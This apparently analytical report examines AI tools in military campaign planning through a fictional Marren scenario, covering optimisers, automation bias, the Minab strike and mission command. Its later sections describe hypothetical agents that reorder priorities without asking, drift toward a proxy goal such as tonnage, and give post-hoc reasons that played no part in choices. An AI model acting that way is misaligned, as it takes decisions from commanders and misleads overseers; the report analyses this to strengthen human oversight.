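- what a change would cost (two southern loads for each extra northern one)
- how old the demand figures are, and which planned operations have no logged demand behind them
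- the weights and hard limits in use, who set them and when they expire

The software can fill in most of this from its own calculations. The first and fifth items also require a list of the operations the commander has in mind, which a supply system may not contain. Someone from the planning staff has to provide the list and keep it current.

### A formula that people can read

Human staffs make the same mistake. A transport officer who always supplies the nearest units first would also send 450 loads south and 25 north. That officer may never have stated the rule, so nobody can object to it. Anyone who reads the optimiser's objective, *maximise s + n*, can see that a northern load counts the same as a southern one. The staff can change the weight, run the program again and show the commander all three plans within minutes. They can also use the program to calculate how many trucks the attack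 would require. An explicit objective is easier to inspect and correct than a habit, which is a strong argument for using optimisers.

The argument is weaker for a theatre headquarters, where the formula might have thousands of terms and a contractor might have chosen half the weights. Unstated habits can also reflect useful knowledge. For example, an experienced transport officer who heard over dinner about an upcoming attack might quietly keep forty trucks back for it.

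Anyone who reads the formula can find the equal weights, but nothing in it shows that 50 loads are missing, and the limit *n ≤ 100* looks like an ordinary fact about the northern units. The officer planning the attack would recognise the error at once, but has no reason to open the supply software unless asked to check the numbers.

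## Comparing options and approving the plan

Once the wargames are finished and the trucks allocated, the Marren staff asks the commander to choose an option. At a decision briefing, officers usually restate the mission and the higher commander's intent, show each option on a map, compare the options in a table and recommend one. The commander may have an hour for this. By then, other people, using software, have decided most of what the slides contain.

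### What the table settles

Suppose the staff shows three plans, each scored from 0 to 10 on every criterion, with higher scores better.

| Criterion | Weight | Landing by sea | Overland, convoys by day | Overland, convoys by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Safety of the force | 0.3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Civilian access to the road | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

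The landing scores highest, and the night convoys, which leave the road to families during the day, come last. But these weights put speed above civilian traffic, and the commander has already told the staff that civilian traffic matters more. Perhaps somebody kept the weights from the last exercise. With speed at 0.4 and civilian access at 0.3, the night convoys win by 6.1 to 6.0, even though speed still has the larger weight.

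The choice of which plans to show the commander can hide more than the weights do. If a filter had kept only the two fastest plans, which both score 3 on civilian access, that criterion could not favour either plan, whatever its weight. The commander might then reasonably conclude that civilians had no bearing on the decision.

The scores themselves rest on assumptions. The landing's 9 for speed may depend on engineers clearing the harbour mines in four days. If the table doesn't show that assumption, the commander can't ask what happens if the work takes twelve.

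### Informed and nominal approval

Approval is nominal when the commander formally consents to a plan without having examined its assumptions and trade-offs. The signature alone doesn't show whether the commander has examined them. One way to recognise nominal approval is to ask what the commander could explain or change in the plan.

An informed commander at Marren could explain why the landing is better than the night convoys, what the force gives up by choosing it, and which assumption, if false, would reverse the choice. They could also change the weight of a criterion, bring back a rejected plan or postpone the decision. A commander who can only accept or reject the recommendation has much less control, even if the recommendation is excellent.

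A commander can give informed approval without checking every detail. Field Marshal Slim had other officers write most of his orders, but he could question them about what they wrote. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, worries that AI weakens this safeguard. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, he contrasts planners with different expertise, who check one another, with software whose reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

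His concern applies more to language models than to optimisers, because anyone can read an optimiser's weights. It also applies to some human staffs, since a chief of staff who drops an option the night before the briefing may leave less of a trace than software would.

### Two games at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two training games from July 2025 in which players used Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game about the Pacific. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in an earlier experiment, but the team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the rules allowed.

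Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team built on it and realised only after half an hour of play that it would not work. Even then, one player defended it: "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it took so long to adjust the plan.

That player showed clear automation bias, because the contrary evidence was already available. But the team did find the flaw. Any first draft can also anchor the people who work from it, so a junior officer might have defended a colonel's plan just as stubbornly. The article gives no result for a team that started from a human draft, which would help separate automation bias from anchoring.

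In the other game, on 1 July, officers training as Army strategists wrote US policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply deferred to it. Yet neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out since it became less prominent in the news.

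Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to how language models work, arguing that a model can only extend patterns from its training and that no amount of prompting will produce an insight beyond them. One exercise can't support such a broad conclusion, and Taiwan is an odd example because it comes up constantly in writing about conflict between the United States and China. Donovan might well have raised it if a student had asked what the proposal was missing, and a newer model might do so without being asked. The game does illustrate that a staff and its software can miss the same thing, in which case their agreement is no reason for confidence.

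Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential". The second game was also about national policy, a level above campaign planning.

### Experiments on automation bias

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence that people defer to machines. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task, some alone and some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it missed the problem more often than those working alone. Students also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. The first mistake is especially likely in a decision briefing, because nothing on the slides draws attention to an omitted plan.

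Professional training doesn't prevent automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, tested airline pilots on simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A commander can therefore confidently explain a decision without having seen the evidence for it. An aide can test the commander's understanding by asking about something the slides left out.

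In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could leave them worse at judging an AI recommendation than no course would.

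These studies tested students, airline pilots and the general public. The nearest military sample is 64 medical staff who chose which AI they would delegate triage decisions to, and that choice doesn't show whether they would have caught bad advice. None of the participants chose a campaign plan with a staff to debate it.

Deference is easiest to spot when the person and the machine disagree. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied what happens when a person may agree with an AI's decision but not with its reasons. They measured the values of 121 adults in the United States and Britain with a questionnaire, then showed each of them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to every dilemma:

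| Adviser | Recommends what the participant's values favour | Argues from the participant's values | Chosen as the one to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Only the decision matches | Yes | No | 29% |
| Only the reasons match | No | Yes | 40% |

Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but argued for the opposite choice. This preference weakened when they considered giving the advisers new tasks. Participants were also more likely to turn down all three advisers when an adviser would have more control. They did so in 12% of cases when they wanted advice, 27% when they wanted a draft message and 38% when the adviser would act for them.

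Park and colleagues measured preferences, so their results don't show whether anyone made a better decision. They also used the questionnaire to infer what each person's values favoured, instead of asking what the person would do.

The distinction is still useful at Marren. Suppose two advisers both recommend moving military convoys at night, one because families need the road in daylight and the other because trucks are harder to hit in the dark. The commander agrees with both and sees no reason to ask further. Then the enemy acquires drones with good night vision. The second adviser moves the convoys back to daytime, and the families lose the road under a plan the commander thought was protecting them.

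The popularity of the dissenting adviser also suggests a way to present rejected plans. An officer who recommends the landing could first make the strongest case that the night convoys would serve the commander's purpose of keeping people in their homes.

### Six thousand options in an hour

In DASH-2, the Air Force's experiment on matching weapons to targets, two vendors' tools needed only an hour to produce more than 6,000 solutions each, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Spending one minute on each solution from a single vendor would take

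*6,000 × 1 minute = 6,000 minutes = 100 staff-hours*

and both sets would take 200. Ten officers trying to keep pace with one vendor's software would have six seconds per solution.

Nobody needs to read all the solutions, since many are probably minor variations and each problem needs only one good answer. So the headquarters filters the roughly 300 solutions per problem down to the three that fit on the slide. The commander can still choose badly among those three, but whoever wrote the filter's rule has already decided against the rest.

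Software can apply some rules well. If 70% of 300 options are valid, a check of ranges and fuel might remove most of the other 90 or so before anyone wastes time on them. Checking a plan against the campaign's purpose takes much longer. An officer may be able to tell in a minute whether a missile can reach its target, but might need an hour to judge whether a plan would keep families in the province. At that rate, 300 plans would take one officer more than seven working weeks.

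A human staff also narrows the options. If it has time to develop only three plans, it never considers the others, and the commander has no record of them to question. A machine's long list at least makes it possible to review the rejected plans, provided someone keeps the list and the rule used to shorten it.

### Operation Epic Fury

The main wartime evidence on how people approve AI-assisted recommendations comes from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. This evidence is about targeting, which is narrower and much faster than campaign planning.

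Officials have consistently said that people made the decisions. Besides Admiral Cooper's promise about final decisions, commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguished AI that supports strikes from AI that controls them. However, witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

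Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon's systems had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", though he didn't specify which part of the process now took seconds. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives figures of roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes over the whole 38-day campaign, or about 340 a day. An article in Just Security says the first day's figure was ten times what the military could process before Maven.

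A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that pace alone doesn't show that approval was nominal, because many people review targets at the same time and analysts had prepared some of them years before the war. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 staff-hours, which 21 people could provide in a day in three eight-hour shifts of seven. Central Command could certainly have found that many people. Officials have not published how long reviewers spent.

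Accounts differ on the language model's role. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise targets. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude works with Maven but doesn't directly create targets. Both could be loosely true if Claude summarised intelligence that other software or people then used to build the target list.

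### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts are higher. Rona (2026) explains in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target.

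The American government has been slow to give its own account of the strike. Within a week, the military's first damage assessments indicated that the United States was responsible, according to sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings.

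Most accounts trace the mistake to old intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said human analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. The Revolutionary Guard compound beside it was probably on a target list that the United States had built over decades.

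The military had chances to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence were ignored for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder.

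AI's part is less certain. In March, Hegseth's office referred questions about it to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Albergotti's sources blamed people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a different account, which Bloomberg published in October, from people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven had included the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, in its recommendations for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

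Both accounts can be right. Analysts may have left a wrong label in the records, and Maven may have recommended the site because of it. Reviewers may then have treated the recommendation as confirmation, although it added no evidence about the building. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but that person could have done so without checking whether the label was correct.

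This remains a plausible reconstruction. The evidence for a US strike and outdated records is strong. The claim that staff over-trusted Maven comes from anonymous sources and one news organisation. The public doesn't know who approved the target, how long that person looked at it or whether the warnings were on the screen. It is also unclear whether Maven made a difference, since planners might have chosen the compound from the old list anyway. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings or said when it would.

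Approving a campaign plan is harder than this in one way and easier in another. A recent photograph might have shown that the building in Minab was a school, but the Marren commander has to judge whether families will still be in the province in two months, which no photograph can show. But the commander has only one plan to approve and days to think about it, while Central Command had hundreds of targets a day.

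### Making approval informed

Members of Congress have proposed rules for both kinds of decision. A bipartisan House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That check might not have saved the school, because the military's outdated record did not come from AI and would have confirmed the target. The second source has to be independent of the original mistake, whether or not the source is AI.

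Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a House committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to AI systems that influence decisions about the use of force, including operational planning tools. This would subject Thunderforge and similar tools to some governance, but a rule that only required a human signature would not ensure that the approval was informed.

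According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. There is a good case for this. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the original mistake, since a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Software can make approval better informed when it checks evidence that the recommendation wasn't based on.

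Planning staffs can also think through a problem before consulting AI, as Wilcox and Metcalf recommend. At Marren, two officers could write a one-page plan from the commander's intent before anyone opens the software's list. If their plan puts the convoys on the road at night and none of the three options on the slide does, the staff would have to explain why.

Delaying the use of AI may not be enough on its own. In the Pacific game, the organisers discouraged early use of Donovan, but its first plan still anchored the team. If the players had finished their own plan first, they would at least have had something to compare Donovan's with. But people also become attached to their own drafts, and may reject a better plan because a machine wrote it. Writing a human plan first also doesn't fix a gap that everyone shares, such as Taiwan.

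The staff should also give reasons for the options it rejects. Writing 297 explanations is impractical, but the filter can count how many plans each rule removed. It might have dropped 180 plans because they took longer than two weeks, 60 because of expected losses and 57 as near-duplicates. A commander who sees the first number can ask how many of the 180 kept the road open to families in daylight. The counts should come from the filter itself, because a language model asked afterwards why it dropped a plan may give a convincing reason that played no part in the choice.

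Reading a random sample of the rejected plans would provide another check. Suppose the commander would have preferred 15 of the 297 rejected plans. An officer who reads 60 of them at a minute each has about a 97% chance of reading at least one of the 15. If there is only one such plan, the chance falls to 20%. The officer also has to recognise it in a minute, so sampling is better for detecting a bad filter than for finding a particular plan.

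All of this takes time, and a headquarters with a fast system is tempted to cut that time short. Four officers with five hours each can spend four minutes on each of 300 plans, or an hour and forty minutes on each of 12. Only the shorter list gives them time to question assumptions, and it depends on somebody having checked the filter that produced it. Wilcox and Metcalf add that planners should stop using AI whenever it starts to erode their understanding of the plan, because they will have to brief it and answer for the results. They offer this as a principle and report no trial of it. The study of airline pilots gives it some indirect support, since the pilots who felt responsible checked more, but telling people they were accountable did not help.

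At Marren, the staff could send the commander the three plans, the weights and the counts of rejected options in the evening and hold the briefing the next morning. That takes twelve hours out of the weeks left before the first snow. If the enemy is about to blow up the cranes, the commander may have to decide that night, and in that case should know which assumptions nobody has checked.

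## Issuing orders and adapting the plan: what happens to subordinates' initiative

If the Marren commander chooses the night convoys, which leave the coast road to families during the day, the staff has to turn that choice into orders for people who mostly weren't at the briefing. Software can write the orders in minutes and keep changing them once the operation starts. Officers disagree about whether this gives subordinates more or less room to use their own judgment.

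### How intent travels down

Subordinates learn what the commander wants only partly from the written order. Each writes their own order from it and then gives a back-brief, telling the commander how they plan to carry it out. At Marren, the officer in charge of the convoys might say, "We drive from dusk to dawn, and if we fall behind we keep going until noon." The commander can then explain that families need the road in the morning.

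Next, the subordinate commanders rehearse the operation around a large map, going through it in order and describing what each unit will do. The engineers say they will sweep the road for mines at first light, which takes three hours. The officer who works with the local police points out that families will already be queuing by then. Nobody could have found this conflict by reading one unit's order, because each unit's part made sense by itself.

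*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes the Army's present methods as slow but suggests that some of the repetition serves a purpose. Staffs say the same thing several times and in several forms, work out ideas in groups and restate one another's concepts, which gives tired people enough common understanding and trust to keep working toward the same end. McDowell and colleagues, who work for the US Army, warn that new technology often replaces these habits. They offer this as a proposal and did not test it.

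In Shattuck's experiment, officers who had served longer under the same commander were no better at matching the commander's intent. Time together may do little good if officers rarely use it to explain their purposes to each other.

Planning together also spreads understanding within the staff. Richard and colleagues describe a system that gives supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate AI agents. Each agent returns a sound plan, but the three plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Officers doing this work would probably find the contradiction when they tried to coordinate, and would remember why the timetable was set as it was. A software check might also find it, but no officer would learn anything about the timetable that way.

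Major Robert Rose makes a similar argument in Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026). His example is a battalion that has to break through an obstacle behind a smokescreen. The staff needs to know how long the smoke must last, how many smoke rounds the guns have and whether enemy radar can locate those guns. Rose argues that officers who haven't worked through such details can't judge an AI's plan, and that nobody can predict which detail will matter.

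Not all staff work teaches people something, though. Rose himself wants AI to fill in the tables that show which unit does what and when. An intelligence team in the 11th Airborne Division built a tool for one such table, the one that assigns drones and other sensors to tasks. Redoing that table by hand when a commander changes priorities can take well over an hour. At Marren, software could copy the convoy times into every annex while the engineers and the police liaison officer still worked out those times together.

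### The case that AI weakens mission command

Moltke advised commanders to order no more than necessary, and the work of writing orders helped limit how much they ordered. An officer who needs ten minutes to write out a task properly can write 60 in ten hours. Software could produce 600 in less time than it takes to read them. A brigade commander who receives 600 tasks has less room to choose a method, and departing from any one of them may disrupt others.

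McDowell and colleagues want AI to produce much more detailed courses of action than staffs do now, partly so that lower headquarters can adopt them faster. Such detail restricts subordinates if the order requires them to follow it. For example, a convoy timetable saves a brigade work if the brigade may change it, but issuing the same timetable as a list of tasks takes the scheduling decision away from the brigade.

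Many officers worry more about what senior commanders can see. The U.S. Army has asked how commanders and staffs can use AI while still enabling mission command, and Air University has summarised officers' papers on the question. Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that senior commanders who have the same live information as their forward subordinates may see little need to leave decisions to them. Major Salvatore Corrado describes how this could happen. A subordinate does something slightly unexpected, a senior commander watching the data feels compelled to step in, and after enough interventions the subordinate stops deciding alone. Captain Esther Yoon adds that linking everything to one operations centre spreads responsibility across a large staff, which makes individuals less willing to take risks.

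At Marren, a brigade commander whose bridge has collapsed might start sending food north in fishing boats. The screen at headquarters would show forty idle trucks and deliveries at half their target. If the task force commander orders the trucks back to work, the brigade will probably wait for instructions next time.

Commanders could already interfere in subordinates' decisions by telephone and drone video, but a commander can watch only a few units at once, which has protected the rest. Software that monitors every convoy and flags each departure from the plan removes that protection. Rose adds that headquarters that demand a lot of data burden their subordinates with reports. He recommends that commanders decide beforehand what information they need for their own decisions and leave the rest to lower levels.

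Giving subordinates more freedom has drawbacks too. In the same issue of the Modern War Journal, Captain Christine Hogestyn points out that when too many units choose their own targets, they often choose badly and waste ammunition. Similarly, five Marren battalions might each use their initiative to request the same engineers.

Wilcox and Metcalf are more concerned about the staff. They write that good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome will affect them personally, because the commander will decide based on their advice and soldiers will live with the result. An officer who forwards a generated order may not feel that ownership. Wilcox and Metcalf also doubt that an automated staff could handle the situations mission command produces, such as when a subordinate's success suggests a new goal for the whole operation, or when a subordinate can succeed only by taking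 a neighbour's reserves.

### Can a model reason about something new?

Wilcox and Metcalf base part of their case on the claim that models can only extend patterns from their training. They argue that command in war requires abductive reasoning, which they describe as making inferences about problems nobody has met before. They conclude that a force relying on models would be fragile, because war keeps producing surprises.

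An AI system built from old examples can produce something new. By late 2026, AI models had settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and the answers could not have been in their training text.

The claim is harder to dismiss for war. Suppose the enemy garrison at Marren, which everyone expects to blow up the cranes, starts repairing them. The enemy may be expecting ships, preparing to bargain or baiting a trap. A current model can suggest all three explanations and probably others, but choosing which one to act on is harder. Mathematicians and proof-checking software can test a proof before anyone relies on it, but the commander may not learn which explanation was right until after the landing.

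The evidence closest to planning is mixed. Models did poorly on the MA-Bench items that required judgments not stated in any document, but the company commanders in Shattuck's study also struggled when events departed from the plan. The two tests are too different to show whether people or models cope better with surprises.

### The case that AI strengthens mission command

Subordinates can act independently with less risk of colliding if they know where everybody else is. In another paper that Air University summarised for the U.S. Army, Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argues that AI can give them this information while they work from orders that state the result and leave the method open. Captain Elizabeth McLamb expects AI to help lower-level officers compare many options quickly, but adds that senior commanders must explicitly delegate authority and resist the centralised control that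 the same networks make possible.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, think each level of command should see a different picture of the operation. They think mission command works best when detailed data flows up and short statements of intent flow down. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They want AI to organise the data from the field and send each commander only what that commander needs. For example, instead of forty updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion would get one sentence saying that the main supply route is blocked and recommending another within four hours.

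Reducing forty reports to one sentence would spare a busy commander a lot of reading, but the filter also limits what the commander can take the initiative on. If the sentence omits the 200 families stranded at the Marren bridge, the battalion will take the other route and leave them there. Matei and Reed base the filter on questions the commander has listed in advance, so it is likely to miss things nobody thought to ask about. The battalion would at least need a way to open the original reports.

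Faster staff work could give subordinates more time. Under the Army's one-third rule, a headquarters with 72 hours before an operation may use 24 for its own planning and must leave 48 for its subordinates. If software cuts the headquarters' share to 12 hours, its brigades get 60. If the brigades follow the same rule, their battalions get 40 hours instead of 32, and the extra eight are enough for another rehearsal. The benefit disappears if the headquarters uses the 12 hours it saved to improve its own order.

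AI may also preserve more of the commander's intent when it turns speech into orders, as the 101st Airborne officers argued in their Modern War Institute article. A commander who explains aloud why families need the road in the mornings gives a reason that a hurried writer might cut. The headquarters could send subordinates the recording with the order, so that they hear the commander's emphasis. The order and recording don't replace the back-brief, because even a perfect transcript doesn't show how subordinates understood it.

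McDowell and colleagues are more ambitious, and hope AI could keep a force coordinated when the enemy jams its communications. Each unit would run its own copy of the planning software, which would estimate what the other units know and are likely to do. In their fictional example, a major cut off by jamming chooses the bolder of two plans after the software predicts that the neighbouring units can join in. Moltke similarly trained his officers to predict one another's actions without being in contact.

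This depends on the copies agreeing. Richard and colleagues note that two staffs using the same AI agent on the same problem can get different plans without either making a mistake. Two jammed battalions at Marren might each move based on a wrong prediction about the other. Branch plans agreed beforehand would be safer, though they can cover only events somebody foresaw.

Even a good shared picture doesn't create trust. A War on the Rocks article traces initiative to education, shared experience and practice in making decisions. In a paper on the Air University list, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick McLaughlin argues that AI can't replace this slow work. He wants exercises to include deliberate chaos so that junior leaders get used to making decisions and their superiors get used to letting them.

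### What anyone has measured

People have mainly measured speed. Matei and Reed cite a simulation by systems-engineering students at West Point in which AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it by 30%, from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. That is a useful gain, but it doesn't show whether the people firing had more freedom to decide or better understood the purpose.

Rose writes that he has never seen an author cite data from the Army's combat training centres showing that AI sped up a unit's decisions. He also reports that a colleague observed ten brigades that had AI software, and all ten still relied on analog tools. The 101st's brigade did use AI for planning, but there was no baseline for comparison.

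Officers' impressions may not be enough to establish whether AI saves time. Rose cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025 and were much weaker than today's, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to AI's current effect on speed. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason for caution when staffs report saving time.

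Matei and Reed suggest measuring trust by how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations. But Richard and colleagues point out that adoption can rise because the recommendations improve or because people stop examining them. They recommend recording when and why people reject a recommendation. Colonel Adam Ropelewski suggests in the Modern War Journal that training-centre staff assess how heavily units rely on AI.

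None of these results shows how often subordinates act on the commander's intent. To find out, researchers could repeat Shattuck's experiment with two groups of headquarters, one writing its orders with AI and the other without. They could also count the tasks in each order and how often a senior commander stepped in. If about 34% of decisions match without AI, as Shattuck found, detecting a rise to 50% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 150 decisions per group, compared with Shattuck's 32 in total.

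### When an agent changes the priorities

So far the dispute has mostly been about tools that inform people or draft orders for them. An AI agent that adjusts a plan during the operation raises another problem. Richard and colleagues illustrate it in a scenario they call "Initiative or insubordination", where an imagined agent links the strategic, operational and tactical levels. It turns guidance from above into instructions for each level, passes news upward and reorders priorities as the situation changes, without waiting to be asked.

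Suppose such an agent manages the engineers at Marren. Each morning they sweep the coast road for mines so that families can use it, and then work on the bridge. On the ninth day the agent tells them to work on the bridge first. They would receive the same instruction for either of two reasons. The agent may have received a report that the bridge will fail within two days, which would stop both the convoys and the families. Or it may be measuring "keep the road open" by the tonnes delivered at night, to which the morning sweep contributes little.

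The agent may have changed the priorities because the bridge is about to fail, which is how the commander would want it to adapt the plan, or because it is counting tonnes, which is a different aim. The commander can't tell which from the new list of priorities, and the list may produce good results for a while in either case. Human decisions can be just as ambiguous, as the coincidental matches in Shattuck's experiment showed.

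The change also spreads as the brigade sends its escorts to the bridge, the battalions move their guard posts and the companies rearrange their shifts. By the time the commander asks about the unswept road, dozens of people have acted on the new priority, and reversing it means giving each of them new orders. In the scenario, the agents at each level exchange summaries in ordinary language, so a reason such as "bridge may fail by Thursday" could be left out as they are passed down.

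Even at a low error rate, mistakes accumulate. Suppose the agent changes priorities four times a day and misreads the intent 5% of the time. After ten days it will have made 40 changes, two of them wrong on average, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%. The commander would have to review all 40 to find the mistakes.

Changing orders too often can also do harm, even when each change is correct. If a brigade needs eight hours to plan and rehearse a new task, and the agent changes the task every six hours, the brigade will never finish preparing. Before making a change, the agent should compare the expected gain with the loss from disruption. If a change would deliver ten more loads a day for the remaining three days, it would gain 30 loads. If the disruption would lose 40, the brigade should continue with its current task.

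AI agents can also drift gradually from their assigned goal. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened during long tasks or under pressure from the agents' surroundings. In other tests, agents with high overall success rates still adapted slowly or wastefully when someone changed the goal partway through. These experiments were not military. Richard and colleagues did not test a command system themselves, and they found no accepted standard for telling drift from sound adaptation.

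It would help if each change came with a short notice stating what fact prompted it, which part of the intent it serves, what it gives up and when it expires. For the engineers, the notice might read, "Bridge inspection at 0400 found cracking. Repair keeps the road usable for families and convoys. Road sweep delayed until noon today only." The notice should also link to the inspection report, because the agent's stated reason may not be the real one. The brigade commander could then see that the agent has closed the road to families for a morning, and object if that is too long.

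### Who may change what

Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as events unfold. Reordering priorities is control, so an agent that does it without asking has taken over decisions people used to make, even if nobody meant to hand them over. Its real authority then comes from the software it can access. For example, an agent that can send orders to the engineers can re-task them, whatever the commander intended.

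Disciplined initiative has limits too, but they depend on the subordinate's judgment. The Marren commander could give an agent narrower limits:

| Change | Brigade commander | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Send a night convoy by another route | Decides and reports | Decides and reports at once |
| Move engineers from the bridge to the road sweep | Decides | Proposes it to the brigade commander |
| Run one urgent convoy by day | Asks if there is time, otherwise decides | Asks, and waits if nobody answers |
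| Put tonnage ahead of civilian access | Asks the task force commander | May not do it |

Limits set by type of action leave gaps. In another of Richard and colleagues' examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit to a different support area and moving a unit that is protecting the main attack, which starts in an hour. Both moves are reassignments, so a rule that allowed reassignments would allow both. The Marren limits should therefore also cover consequences, for instance by requiring approval for any change that leaves the road unswept when families start to travel.

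Hogestyn proposes that agents handle long tasks by themselves but always present the result to a person, who can edit it or take over. This works while the link to headquarters is up. If jamming cuts the link when an urgent medical convoy is ready to leave, people may die while the agent waits for approval, whereas the brigade commander on the spot would be expected to decide. Putting the agent under the brigade commander's control, with a link that doesn't run through headquarters, would solve part of the problem.

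Commanders may also want to vary the limits during an operation. Pritchard (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art*, a US Army officer's monograph, calls this "grip". It has two scales, one for the AI's autonomy and one for how far people and machines exchange roles. Pritchard argues that mission command has ways to tighten or loosen control over people but lacks equivalents for AI. He wrote before language models reached headquarters and did not test his framework, but commanders still need a quick way to tighten an agent's limits before, for example, a risky river crossing and relax them afterwards.

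Commanders usually decide how much freedom to give a person based on experience. A brigade commander who has handled two crises well gets more freedom in the third. An agent's record is harder to rely on, because a new model or accumulated memories may have changed its behaviour since then. If all the brigades share an agent that misreads the intent, it can misdirect all of them at once, whereas a brigade commander who makes the same mistake misdirects only one. But the staff can also correct a shared agent for every brigade at once, which is much faster than retraining several commanders.

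In principle, a commander who delegates authority still answers for the result. A human subordinate also answers for their own decision, can explain it in person and can refuse an unlawful order, but nobody can discipline an AI agent. Hogestyn asks who would be liable if an AI contributed to killing the wrong people, and leaves the question open. A headquarters can at least name one officer to answer for each kind of change the agent may make, and give that officer the time and power to stop the change.

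The order should also specify what happens when a subordinate and the agent disagree. For example, a company commander at a Marren checkpoint may see families queuing at dawn while the agent's latest instruction is to keep the road closed. The company commander needs to know whether they are allowed to overrule the agent on their own initiative.

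## Checking whether the plan still serves the intent

In a headquarters, one person may have to certify an AI planning tool before the staff uses it, and another may have to judge a single plan made with it before the commander signs. They need different evidence, because a reliable tool can still produce a bad plan for Marren, and a good plan may be the lucky result of an unreliable tool.

### Claim, evidence and argument

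Engineers in safety-critical industries often set out their reasons for trusting a system in an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers observed, and the argument is the reasoning for why test results support a claim about real use.

For example, the Marren staff might claim that their tool keeps every limit when it summarises a long order. Their evidence is a trial on 50 old orders, in which it kept 99% of the limits. In their argument, the staff have to show that the next order will resemble those 50 and that the tool hasn't changed since the trial. If the old orders averaged 30 pages and the new one has 300, the evidence is correct but only weakly supports the claim.

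Richard and colleagues think the weak part of the case for AI agents is the argument from test results to behaviour in the field. A programme office can run every required test and file good results without having shown that the agent will behave the same way in the field. Their August 2026 review examined 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, and that AI agents weaken all of them.

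| What testers assume | How an agent at Marren could break it |
|---|---|
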